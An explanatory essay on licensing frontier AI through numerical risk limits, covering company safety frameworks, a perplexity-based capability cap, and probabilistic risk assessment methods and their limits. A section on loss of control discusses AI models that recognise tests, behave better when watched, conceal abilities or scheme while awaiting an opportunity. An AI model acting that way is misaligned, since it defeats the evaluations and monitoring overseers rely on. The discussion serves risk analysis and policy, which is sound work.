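For now, Koessler and colleagues still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. They think risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a case alone, and would treat a risk limit as one consideration among several. That advice suits a company better than a licensing body, which must eventually grant or refuse a licence. Capability tests are also becoming less reliable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that few remaining tests are hard enough to show what a model can't do.

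### How company frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in 12 companies' published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked it for consistency.

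The median framework scored 18% overall. No company reached 25% on risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. No company stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. Neither gave an acceptable probability of such harm. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misaligned models and called its thresholds for them exploratory.

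OpenAI and Anthropic also had marginal-risk clauses that let them judge their safeguards against their competitors' practices. Anthropic reasoned that it might relax its requirements if another company had already built a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

The scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a company with good private practices would score badly if its framework was vague, and one that broke the good promises in its framework would still score well. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard. They scored Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so that score may be out of date. Strict scoring does little to explain the missing probabilities, though, because a framework either states an acceptable probability or does not.

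### The proposal to limit AI by its perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide capability limits based on a measure called perplexity. Stanciuc (2026) reported the proposal on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far more able than people, may become relative to humans. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each successive threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

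Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. (In practice, models predict fragments of words, and researchers often quote the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.)

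A perplexity threshold has an advantage over one based on training computation, because it does not go out of date when developers learn to get the same predictive ability from less computation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a member of the evaluation group METR calls perplexity a much better guide than computation for this reason.

But perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. It does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed GPT-5.2. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because companies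 divide text into fragments differently and train on different data.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own loss figures for comparison and includes an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but argues that a complete scheme would have to offset its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A limit on loss alone might lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, and abilities would then grow fastest in the part of training that the limit does not cover.

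Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They said only that the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), the commentator Stephen Downes dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a licensing law could provide for inspections and penalties. Tying the limit to a level of risk would be harder, because nobody knows what perplexity score corresponds to a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control, and a model could help with a biological attack well before it exceeded human ability in general.

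### Who should set the limit, and what it should count

Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Koessler and colleagues likewise think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk limits. They encourage companies to experiment with limits in the meantime, because companies already decide what risk to accept every time they release a model. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, almost no company described seeking outside guidance on what level of risk to accept.

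Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found that no major government framework for AI defines acceptable risk in numbers. They propose that a public authority set the acceptable probability of failure, which is a value judgement, and that engineers then test whether a system meets it. Their test is for accidental errors in systems such as automatic brakes and does not cover malicious use, so it would not be enough to decide a licence application for a frontier system. Separating the two jobs is still a good idea, because an official who both sets the limit and judges the estimate can quietly adjust one to suit the other.

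An agency has the expertise to set the level of risk but a weak claim to decide how many lives a country should risk. A legislature has a better claim but revises laws slowly. The legislature could reasonably set the total risk budget and leave the agency to allocate it after public consultation. Even this would leave most of the people at risk unrepresented. If an American regulator accepted a one in a million chance of extinction, about 96% of the people exposed would live in other countries.

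People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about the limit, because they disagree about how bad extinction would be. Some consider it as bad as the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive, while others consider it far worse because it also prevents every later generation from existing. If a regulator also counted 100 billion future people, it could allow the imaginary model that saves 100,000 lives a year only about a one in a million yearly chance of causing extinction, instead of 1 in 80,000. Critics of counting future people reply that nobody is harmed by never being born. They can also object that the number of future people is a guess, and that a regulator using a large enough guess would have to forbid almost anything.

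Supporters of faster development can argue that delay could harm future generations as well as lead to deaths now, because AI might reduce other threats to humanity. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction from pandemics is 3 in a million, and a model would cut it to 1 in a million while adding a separate extinction risk of 1 in a million. Refusing the licence would then leave the total risk at 3 in a million instead of 2. However, this argument depends on estimates of how much risk the model would remove and how much it would add, and a developer has a strong incentive to overstate the reduction.

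Others refuse to weigh the risk against the benefits at all, because most people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn partly from the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, that treats some risks as intolerable whatever the benefits. But hardly any activity has zero chance of contributing to a disaster. A ban therefore has to name the conduct it forbids, such as releasing a model with a certain ability, which makes it another capability threshold.

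A regulator could accommodate part of each view by setting two levels of risk, as British nuclear inspectors do. Above the upper level, it would refuse the licence whatever the benefits. Below it, the developer would have to show both that the benefits justify the remaining risk and that further safeguards would cost grossly more than they are worth. The dispute over future generations would then mostly concern the upper level, which the legislature could debate openly before any company's model was under review.

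## Estimating the probability and size of a catastrophe

If a regulator decides that a licensed AI model may add at most 5 in a million to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, it needs an estimate of how much a given model would add. Developers' tests do not provide that estimate. A test might show that a model can solve 80% of a set of hacking problems, but Touzet and colleagues call such scores inputs to a risk calculation, not its output.

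Analysts adapt the probabilistic risk assessment used for nuclear reactors. They choose scenarios, estimate the probability of each step and the size of the harm, and combine the estimates into an exceedance curve.

### Listing hazards and choosing scenarios

Engineers cannot search a general-purpose AI model for hazards part by part, as they can a reactor. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) therefore organises the search around four features: what the system can do, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and other resources, and the parts of society it could damage. An assessor takes one feature at a time, holds the others fixed, and asks what harm would become possible if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be. The assessor then looks at combinations, because good reasoning and expertise in computer security may be harmless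 until the system also has privileged access to a network.

The assessor has to consider harm from a system's competence as well as from its errors. Ordinary tests mostly catch errors, so a system that carries out a harmful plan well may score highly on them.

A thorough search produces more scenarios than anyone can analyse. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), mostly from the research organisation SaferAI, combined types of attacker, target and method for cyberattacks alone and got 560 combinations. They dropped the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, and chose a small representative set. They acknowledge that this favours attacks resembling past ones, but defend it because they look only 12 months ahead. That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but unusual attacks may matter most for tail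 risk.

The chosen scenarios also cover only part of the risk. If they account for a fifth of it, the total risk is five times their sum, but that fraction is a matter of judgement.

### From a hazard to a harm

The event trees and fault trees used for reactors also work for attacks. Take an invented example in which two groups a year attempt an attack that could kill many people. Without AI, each group has a 1% chance of success. A certain AI model raises this to 3% for any group that gets usable help from it, and 20% of groups do. The event tree has one branch for those groups and another for the rest:

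- Successful attacks a year without the model: 2 × 0.01 = 0.02
- Successful attacks a year with the model: 2 × (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.03) = 0.028
- Added by the model: 0.008, or one attack every 125 years on average

A fault tree can show where the 20% comes from. Suppose a group can get help either by evading the developer's safeguards, with a 12% chance, or by using a stolen copy of the model, with a 9% chance. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

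1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.20

When a group needs every step to work, the analyst multiplies the probabilities instead. The tree also shows how much each precaution would reduce the risk. Even with perfect safeguards, a stolen copy of the model would still lead to 0.0036 extra attacks a year, so the developer would have to improve its security to reduce the risk further.

Wisakanto and colleagues give a simpler formula with three factors, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

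P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

If the factors were 50%, 10% and 1%, the result would be 1 in 2,000. Assessors can break each factor down further. For misuse, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage each successful attack causes. Separating the number of attackers from how often each one tries is useful because AI might increase either without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

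Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests, but they can bias the result. If an attack requires ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the overall chance is only 11%. But a real attacker who fails at one step may find a way around it, and an analyst who specifies every step in detail will miss some of these workarounds. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate different steps, so that the combined figure doesn't match any attack they had in mind.

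### Asking experts for the probabilities

Analysts begin with the risk without AI, which they can sometimes estimate from historical records. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper bound on the rate. For example, if 50 years had passed without a certain kind of attack, a true rate above 6% a year would be hard to believe, because a rate that high would produce 50 years without an attack less than 5% of the time. But that record would be of little use in estimating the risk from attackers with better AI.

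Analysts have to ask experts to estimate the effect of AI. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the standard approach to the Delphi method of 1963, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see anonymous feedback in between. Murray and colleagues use a modified version called IDEA. Each expert first works alone, which stops a confident speaker from swaying the others' first estimates. The group then discusses the answers, and each expert gives a second estimate. For every number, experts state the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within those limits. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

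To connect experts' estimates with AI tests, analysts rank the tasks in a test by difficulty and choose about five. For each task, they ask the experts how likely a group with full access to an AI model would be to complete a given step of the attack if that task were the hardest the model could do reliably. They interpolate between the answers to get a curve that converts a test result into a probability. They can then read the probability for a new model off the curve without consulting the experts again. The curve stops being useful once models can do every task in the test.

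Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice falsified probabilities. They gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities for the case without AI, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and the figures had some evidence behind them. Nobody can yet run the same test on estimates for AI models that do not exist.

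### The cyber and biological studies

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small businesses alone had ten factors, each with five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make up to 50 estimates per round. The researchers saved some work by skipping steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

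The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities grew with the AI's ability, so it was widest for the kind of model that matters most for licensing. The researchers also tested whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average expressed more uncertainty, as they arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, which suggests that some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly adjusted them.

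Because experts are scarce, the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five fictional cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. For the ransomware scenario, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. The human estimates also became more heavy-tailed as the AI's ability rose, while the simulated ones did not. Simulated experts may therefore be adequate for estimating the probability of a step but look unsuitable for estimating a tail.

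The results for all nine scenarios rest largely on the simulated experts. By these estimates, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven scenarios and lowered it in two. Part of the apparent fall was probably an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off some of its highest values. Murray and colleagues call the figures illustrative and advise against using them for decisions. AI has also improved a great deal since October 2025.

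Murray and colleagues describe an alternative method, developed by Rodriguez and others, that measures how much AI reduces the resources an attack requires. The researchers used more than 12,000 real incidents to identify typical attacks. Experts then picked out the steps that use at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduces what those steps require. This is a simpler way to measure how AI helps attackers, but an analyst still has to work out how many more attacks would follow.

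In biological studies, the test is further removed from the harm. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Righetti that starts from a hypothetical experiment in which AI raises the share of science students who can complete difficult laboratory work by ten percentage points. The study then estimates how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become. The estimate depends on how well the students represent a terrorist working in secret, and on how often people with such skills would want to use them for an attack. An older RAND exercise, in which teams played attackers, found that the AI of the time made little difference to the quality of their plans, but it did not measure the yearly probability of an attack.

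### When one step affects the next

The steps of an attack are often not independent, just as two reactor pumps are not independent if one flood could disable both. Suppose an attack has three steps, and groups succeed at each step 10% of the time on average. If the steps were independent, 1 group in 1,000 would complete the attack.

But suppose that one group in ten is skilled and has a 73% chance at each step, while the others have only 3%. The average is still 10%, but about 39 groups in 1,000 complete all three steps, nearly all of them skilled. A group that passes the first step is probably skilled, so its chance of passing the second is 54%, and if it does, its chance of passing the third is 72%. An expert who estimates 10% for each step and multiplies the three will get 1 in 1,000, which is too low by a factor of 39. Help from an AI model can have the same effect as skill, because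 a group that gets help with one step is likely to get it with the others.

For this reason, the experts in the cyber study estimated each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. Murray and colleagues put the answers into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which factors influence which. The diagram can include a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a separate factor. Jackson and colleagues count such networks among the leading approaches for AI, partly because analysts can update them as new test results and incidents come in, but large networks are hard to compute and need many well-judged estimates.

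*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) recommends two other tools, Markov chains and copulas, both common in finance and engineering. A Markov chain describes a system that moves between states, such as normal operation, partial failure and major failure, with a probability for each move. Introducing AI could make partial failures rarer while adding a small chance of going straight from normal operation to major failure. A copula joins separate probability distributions and lets the analyst choose how often their extreme values occur together. This choice matters for tail risk because the most familiar copula, the Gaussian, usually makes the most extreme events almost unrelated.

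Murray and colleagues left out copulas for simplicity. They also did not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although they expect more people to attempt an attack that is likely to work. Leaving out this link tends to make the estimate too low.

### How large the harm could be

The attack in the worked example might kill 50 people or 5 million. Analysts often describe disasters with a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls by the same factor every time the size rises tenfold. If every successful attack kills at least 50 people, the chance that it kills more than *x* is:

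P(more than *x* deaths) = (50 ÷ *x*)ᵃ

A smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 0.8, the chance falls by a factor of about 6 for each tenfold rise in deaths, and with 1.2 by a factor of about 16. Multiplying by the 0.008 extra attacks a year gives two exceedance curves:

| Deaths | Added yearly chance, exponent 0.8 | Added yearly chance, exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 125 |
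| More than 500 | 1 in 790 | 1 in 2,000 |
| More than 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| More than 50,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| More than 5 million | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 125 million |
| More than 500 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 31 billion |

The yearly chance of more than 50,000 deaths is about 30 in a million with the lower exponent and about 2 in a million with the higher one. If a catastrophe means more than 50,000 deaths, the model's risk is about six times the limit of 5 in a million with the lower exponent but within the limit with the higher one, even though the attackers, safeguards and help from AI are the same in both cases.

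The exponent also determines whether the average number of deaths exists at all. When *a* is above 1, the average for each successful attack is:

50 × *a* ÷ (*a* − 1)

With an exponent of 1.2, the average is 300 deaths. When *a* is 1 or less, the average is infinite. We can see why if we divide the possible attacks into bands of 50 to 500 deaths, 500 to 5,000 deaths and so on, each with ten times as many deaths per attack as the one before. With an exponent of 0.8, attacks become only about 6 times rarer from one band to the next, so each band adds about 1.6 times as much to the average as the last, and the sum grows without limit. With an exponent of 1.2, attacks become about 16 times rarer, so each band adds less than the last and the sum approaches a finite value. With an exponent of exactly 1, every band adds the same amount, so the sum still has no limit.

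The average number of deaths per attack must be finite, because no attack can kill more people than are alive. But to calculate it, the analyst has to choose a cap on deaths. With an exponent of 0.8, the average is about 10,700 deaths if the cap is 8 billion and about 1,600 if it is one million. With an exponent of 1.2, the same change lowers the average only from about 290 to about 270. So when the tail is heavy enough, the expected loss depends mostly on the analyst's opinion of the worst case. The chance of more than 50,000 deaths hardly depends on the cap, which is another reason to state a limit as an exceedance probability.

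To choose the exponent, Perrier suggests borrowing a distribution from a similar activity, adding a small probability of extreme failure from a heavy-tailed distribution, and adjusting both as data arrive. This works for the warehouse robots in Perrier's example, which produce plenty of data. For an AI catastrophe, the analyst would have to decide whether the most similar event is a terrorist attack, an epidemic or something else, and might get no new data until the disaster happened. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) derives a heavy tail from a toy model in which a system jumps to a harmful state once some quantity passes a threshold. The result depends on the distribution assumed for that quantity, so it is not evidence that AI losses follow a power law.

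### Simulating the result

Because the inputs are uncertain, multiplying the best guesses can give a misleading result. Suppose an expert thinks there are between 1 and 9 attempts a year, most likely 2. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Here the mean is 3, which is 50% higher than the best guess.

Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to combine many such inputs. A computer draws a value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. In each run, Murray and colleagues take every value from the same expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about others. Mixing experts would produce too few runs in which everything goes badly.

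Their simulation shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, but not how much losses would vary from year to year. They acknowledge this limitation, which is serious for licensing, and say the simulation probably underestimates the total when losses have a heavy tail. They recommend a separate calculation for tail risks.

That calculation needs two loops. In the outer loop, the computer draws values for the unknown quantities, such as the exponent and the number of attackers. In the inner loop, it simulates many years with those values fixed, so that only chance varies. The share of years with more than 50,000 deaths gives one point on an exceedance curve, and each pass through the outer loop produces a new curve. The inner loop must simulate a very large number of years, since with an exponent of 1.2 even a million would include only about two with more than 50,000 deaths.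 Where a formula exists, as in the worked example, using it is quicker and more accurate than simulation.

Analysts should report the spread of the curves as well as their average. If the analyst considers the two exponents equally likely, the average chance of more than 50,000 deaths is about 17 in a million, but 94% of that comes from the lower exponent. A regulator who saw only the average would not know that the chance could be 2 or 32 in a million, depending on the exponent. Reporting the spread does not settle how far to trust either figure.

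Some risk measures from finance leave out the tail. Value at risk is the loss that a firm has a stated probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding. In the example, the chance of an extra attack in any year is below 1%, so the 99% value at risk is zero with either exponent. Expected shortfall, which Perrier also describes, is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. It is 240 deaths with an exponent of 1.2, but infinite with an exponent of 0.8 unless there is a cap.

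### Bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues think exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of precision. They have assessors choose one of six severity bands, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, and a likelihood band, which usually spans a factor of ten. A table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. A disaster in the band starting at 40,000 deaths, with a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, is at level 6. So is one that kills over 500 million people, with a chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million.

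Bands are easier to agree on than exact figures, and the assessors have to write down the reasons for each choice. The summary shows the highest level that any scenario reached, so that a serious risk doesn't disappear into an average. But this makes ten scenarios at level 5 look no worse than one, so a regulator with a limit on total risk could not use the summary alone.

The level in the worked example is very sensitive to the far tail. With an exponent of 0.8, the example would reach level 6 because of a 1 in 50 million chance of more than 500 million deaths. With an exponent of 1.2, none of the smaller outcomes would rise above level 4. The largest outcome would have a chance of about 1 in 31 billion, which has no band because the published table jumps from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a trillion.

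### Finding disasters nobody has listed

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent search for scenarios that nobody has yet imagined. They base it on an American terrorism-insurance programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed fictional attack. For AI, a team of writers would produce a catastrophe story with specific people, decisions and circumstances. Underwriters, who price risks for a living, would then estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. An agency would publish the story with the revised estimate of total risk, and the process would start again.

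An analyst who does not speculate will think of some scenarios anyway. If the chance of thinking of a particular one is π, the analyst underestimates the expected yearly loss by:

(1 − π) × frequency × average severity

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so its expected cost is $100 million a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of it leaves out $70 million of that on average.

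Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to be independent, so that the person who invents a frightening story does not also decide how likely it is. They expect detailed stories to restrain alarm as well as complacency, because a story with many specific conditions gives underwriters more to check and more reasons to lower their estimate of its probability. However, an agency may count the same risk twice if two stories overlap, and a very specific story may represent many similar disasters whose combined probability is much higher.

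The underwriters' estimates are also hard to test, because most of the events will never happen. The mathematics also assumes that average severity is finite. Under a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, the average is infinite unless losses are capped, and the result would depend heavily on the cap.

### Why loss of control is harder to estimate

For misuse, analysts can start with the crimes people commit without AI. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no such baseline. The whole risk comes from the AI, and there is no record of past catastrophes to estimate it from. Analysts might build an event tree with branches for whether a model would act against its developer's intentions, whether it would have the opportunity, whether monitoring would miss it, and whether people could still stop it. Experts can assign a probability to each branch, but the first depends on the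 model's motives, which tests may not reveal.

If a model behaves better when tested than in use, passing a test may be very weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being one that would seriously misbehave, and a test catches 90% of such models. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if misbehaving models can usually recognise the test, and it catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to 0.9%. The developer sees the same result in both cases. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that open-ended testing cannot fully reveal the risks of a system that conceals its abilities.

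They suggest that a constant yearly rate may describe a scheming model quite well, because such a model would avoid giving away when it might act. This seems doubtful, because a model waiting for a good opportunity would be more likely to act once it had more access or weaker supervision, so the rate would change with how people used it. Wisakanto and colleagues make a related point when they reject standard failure-rate calculations for systems that can find new ways to fail.

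Copies of the same model share its flaws, so they can fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one copy fails in a given year is about 10%, and it is almost impossible for 100 to fail together. If a shared flaw makes all the copies fail at once, the chance of any failure in a given year is only 1 in 10,000, but a failure would involve all 1,000 copies. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year in both cases.

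Independent failures would probably warn the company within a decade or two, while the shared flaw could easily stay hidden until it affected every copy. The real pattern presumably lies in between, and Wisakanto and colleagues say that the most crucial need in this part of the field is better methods for modelling such correlated failures.

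## How far a very small probability can be trusted

A developer who reports a one in a million yearly chance of catastrophe has calculated it on the assumption that the assessment contains no serious mistake. The chance of a mistake may be far larger than the chance in the report, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). They wrote *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. The full probability of the catastrophe is:

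P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The developer's report gives only P(*X* | *A*). For illustration, take a reported risk of one in a million, a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the possible flaw. The developer seemed well within the earlier example's limit of 5 in a million, but this total is more than twice that. Even a reported risk of one in a billion would leave the total at about 10 in a million. To meet the limit with the original report, the developer would have to convince the regulator that the chance of a flaw was below about 0.4%.

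### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how common serious mistakes are. Biomedical journals retract about 6 papers in 100,000. One statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many flawed papers are never retracted, so they treat the rate as a lower bound on serious flaws. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though an arithmetic error can kill a patient.

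An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out or its background theory is wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, who were experts and knew how much was at stake, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

A particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State provides a closer parallel to licensing. Its safety report relied on a calculation of about 30 steps, which put the yearly chance of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the reported risk. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a gap in the safety argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such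 collisions are harmless, but if they had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be alive to observe it. The researchers' corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion.

An estimate of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million, but it can be too low by far more. The objection that a mistake could just as easily mean a lower true risk is therefore often right for moderate risks but not for one this small. A more serious difficulty is the value of P(*X* | not *A*), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. If it were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example would be only 1.1 in a million. A regulator could therefore reach almost any conclusion by adjusting a number that nobody can check.

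A second, independent argument is a better answer. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both fail only 1 time in 10,000, and the total in the example falls to about 1.1 in a million. Physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that if dangerous ones were possible, cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain stars. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of that analysis, spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but nobody can be that confident in a chain of reasoning. Two assessments of an AI model may also rely on the same test results or experts, so one error could invalidate both.

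### What testing can show

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3,000,000

All 3 million trials must succeed. If one fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total to make the same claim.

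A developer can automate that many tests of an AI model, but a licence limits the risk per year, and people may use the model billions of times. If it is used a billion times a year and any use could cause the catastrophe, keeping the yearly risk below 5 in a million requires a failure rate per use below 5 in a million billion. Demonstrating that would take about 600 trillion successful trials.

Engineers met the same problem in aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Repairing bugs and extrapolating the improvement did not make testing practical either. For one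 experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined designs in which several separately written programs vote on the answer. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two should fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failure were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. In an earlier experiment, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

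Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failure should expect only a 50:50 chance that it will run for another *t* hours. An observer who concludes after 1,000 hours that the program will probably last a million must have more or less believed it beforehand. A good record with similar products adds little. After *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer who again starts with no opinion should give the next project a (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) chance of success, which is only 92% after ten.

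Faster computers have made long simulated tests practical. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the results is correct. They also argued that no single numerical limit applies to every system. A reactor's shutdown software might be a few lines of code, which engineers can test and analyse far more thoroughly than an air traffic control network. A frontier model is even harder to test and analyse than that network.

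Three million trials are informative only if they resemble real use, which they don't when an attacker is choosing the prompts. If one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, three million random prompts have only a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt. But an attacker who searches methodically needs to find just one, and can then use it repeatedly and share it.

If a model can detect tests, its behaviour elsewhere is no easier to predict from 3 million passes than from one. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that an apparent pass may even be evidence of deception. That is true only if deceptive models are more likely than others to pass, as they might be on a test that honest models find hard. Updates also limit how long a result stays valid. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so testers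 need another long run without failure after each repair.

### The record of past estimates

Nuclear power has the longest record of such estimates. In 1957 American officials polled experts and put the chance of a severe reactor accident at around one in a million per year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, many people believed that core damage would happen once in 100 million reactor-years. The study worked through the accident sequences and reached a best estimate 5,000 times higher, at once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of once in about 3,300, according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides.

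The study's executive summary presented its low accident probabilities with more assurance than the limited data justified, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). A review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and it thought the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The electricity industry's research institute replied, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, that the figures were probably pessimistic and could be too optimistic by a factor of 4 at most. A journal article, *WASH-1400* (1981), compared the prediction with the records of American reactors, then all the world's light-water reactors, then those plus the US Navy's. It concluded that the core-melt estimate could not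 be too low. Including naval reactors lengthens the record, but they differ from civilian ones.

The comparison still depends on what the analyst counts. In rounded figures:

| Reactors and events counted | Reactor-years | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| American power reactors (Three Mile Island) | 5,000 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Power reactors worldwide, counting Chernobyl and Fukushima as one accident each | 20,000 | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
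| The same, counting each damaged reactor (three at Fukushima) | 20,000 | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |

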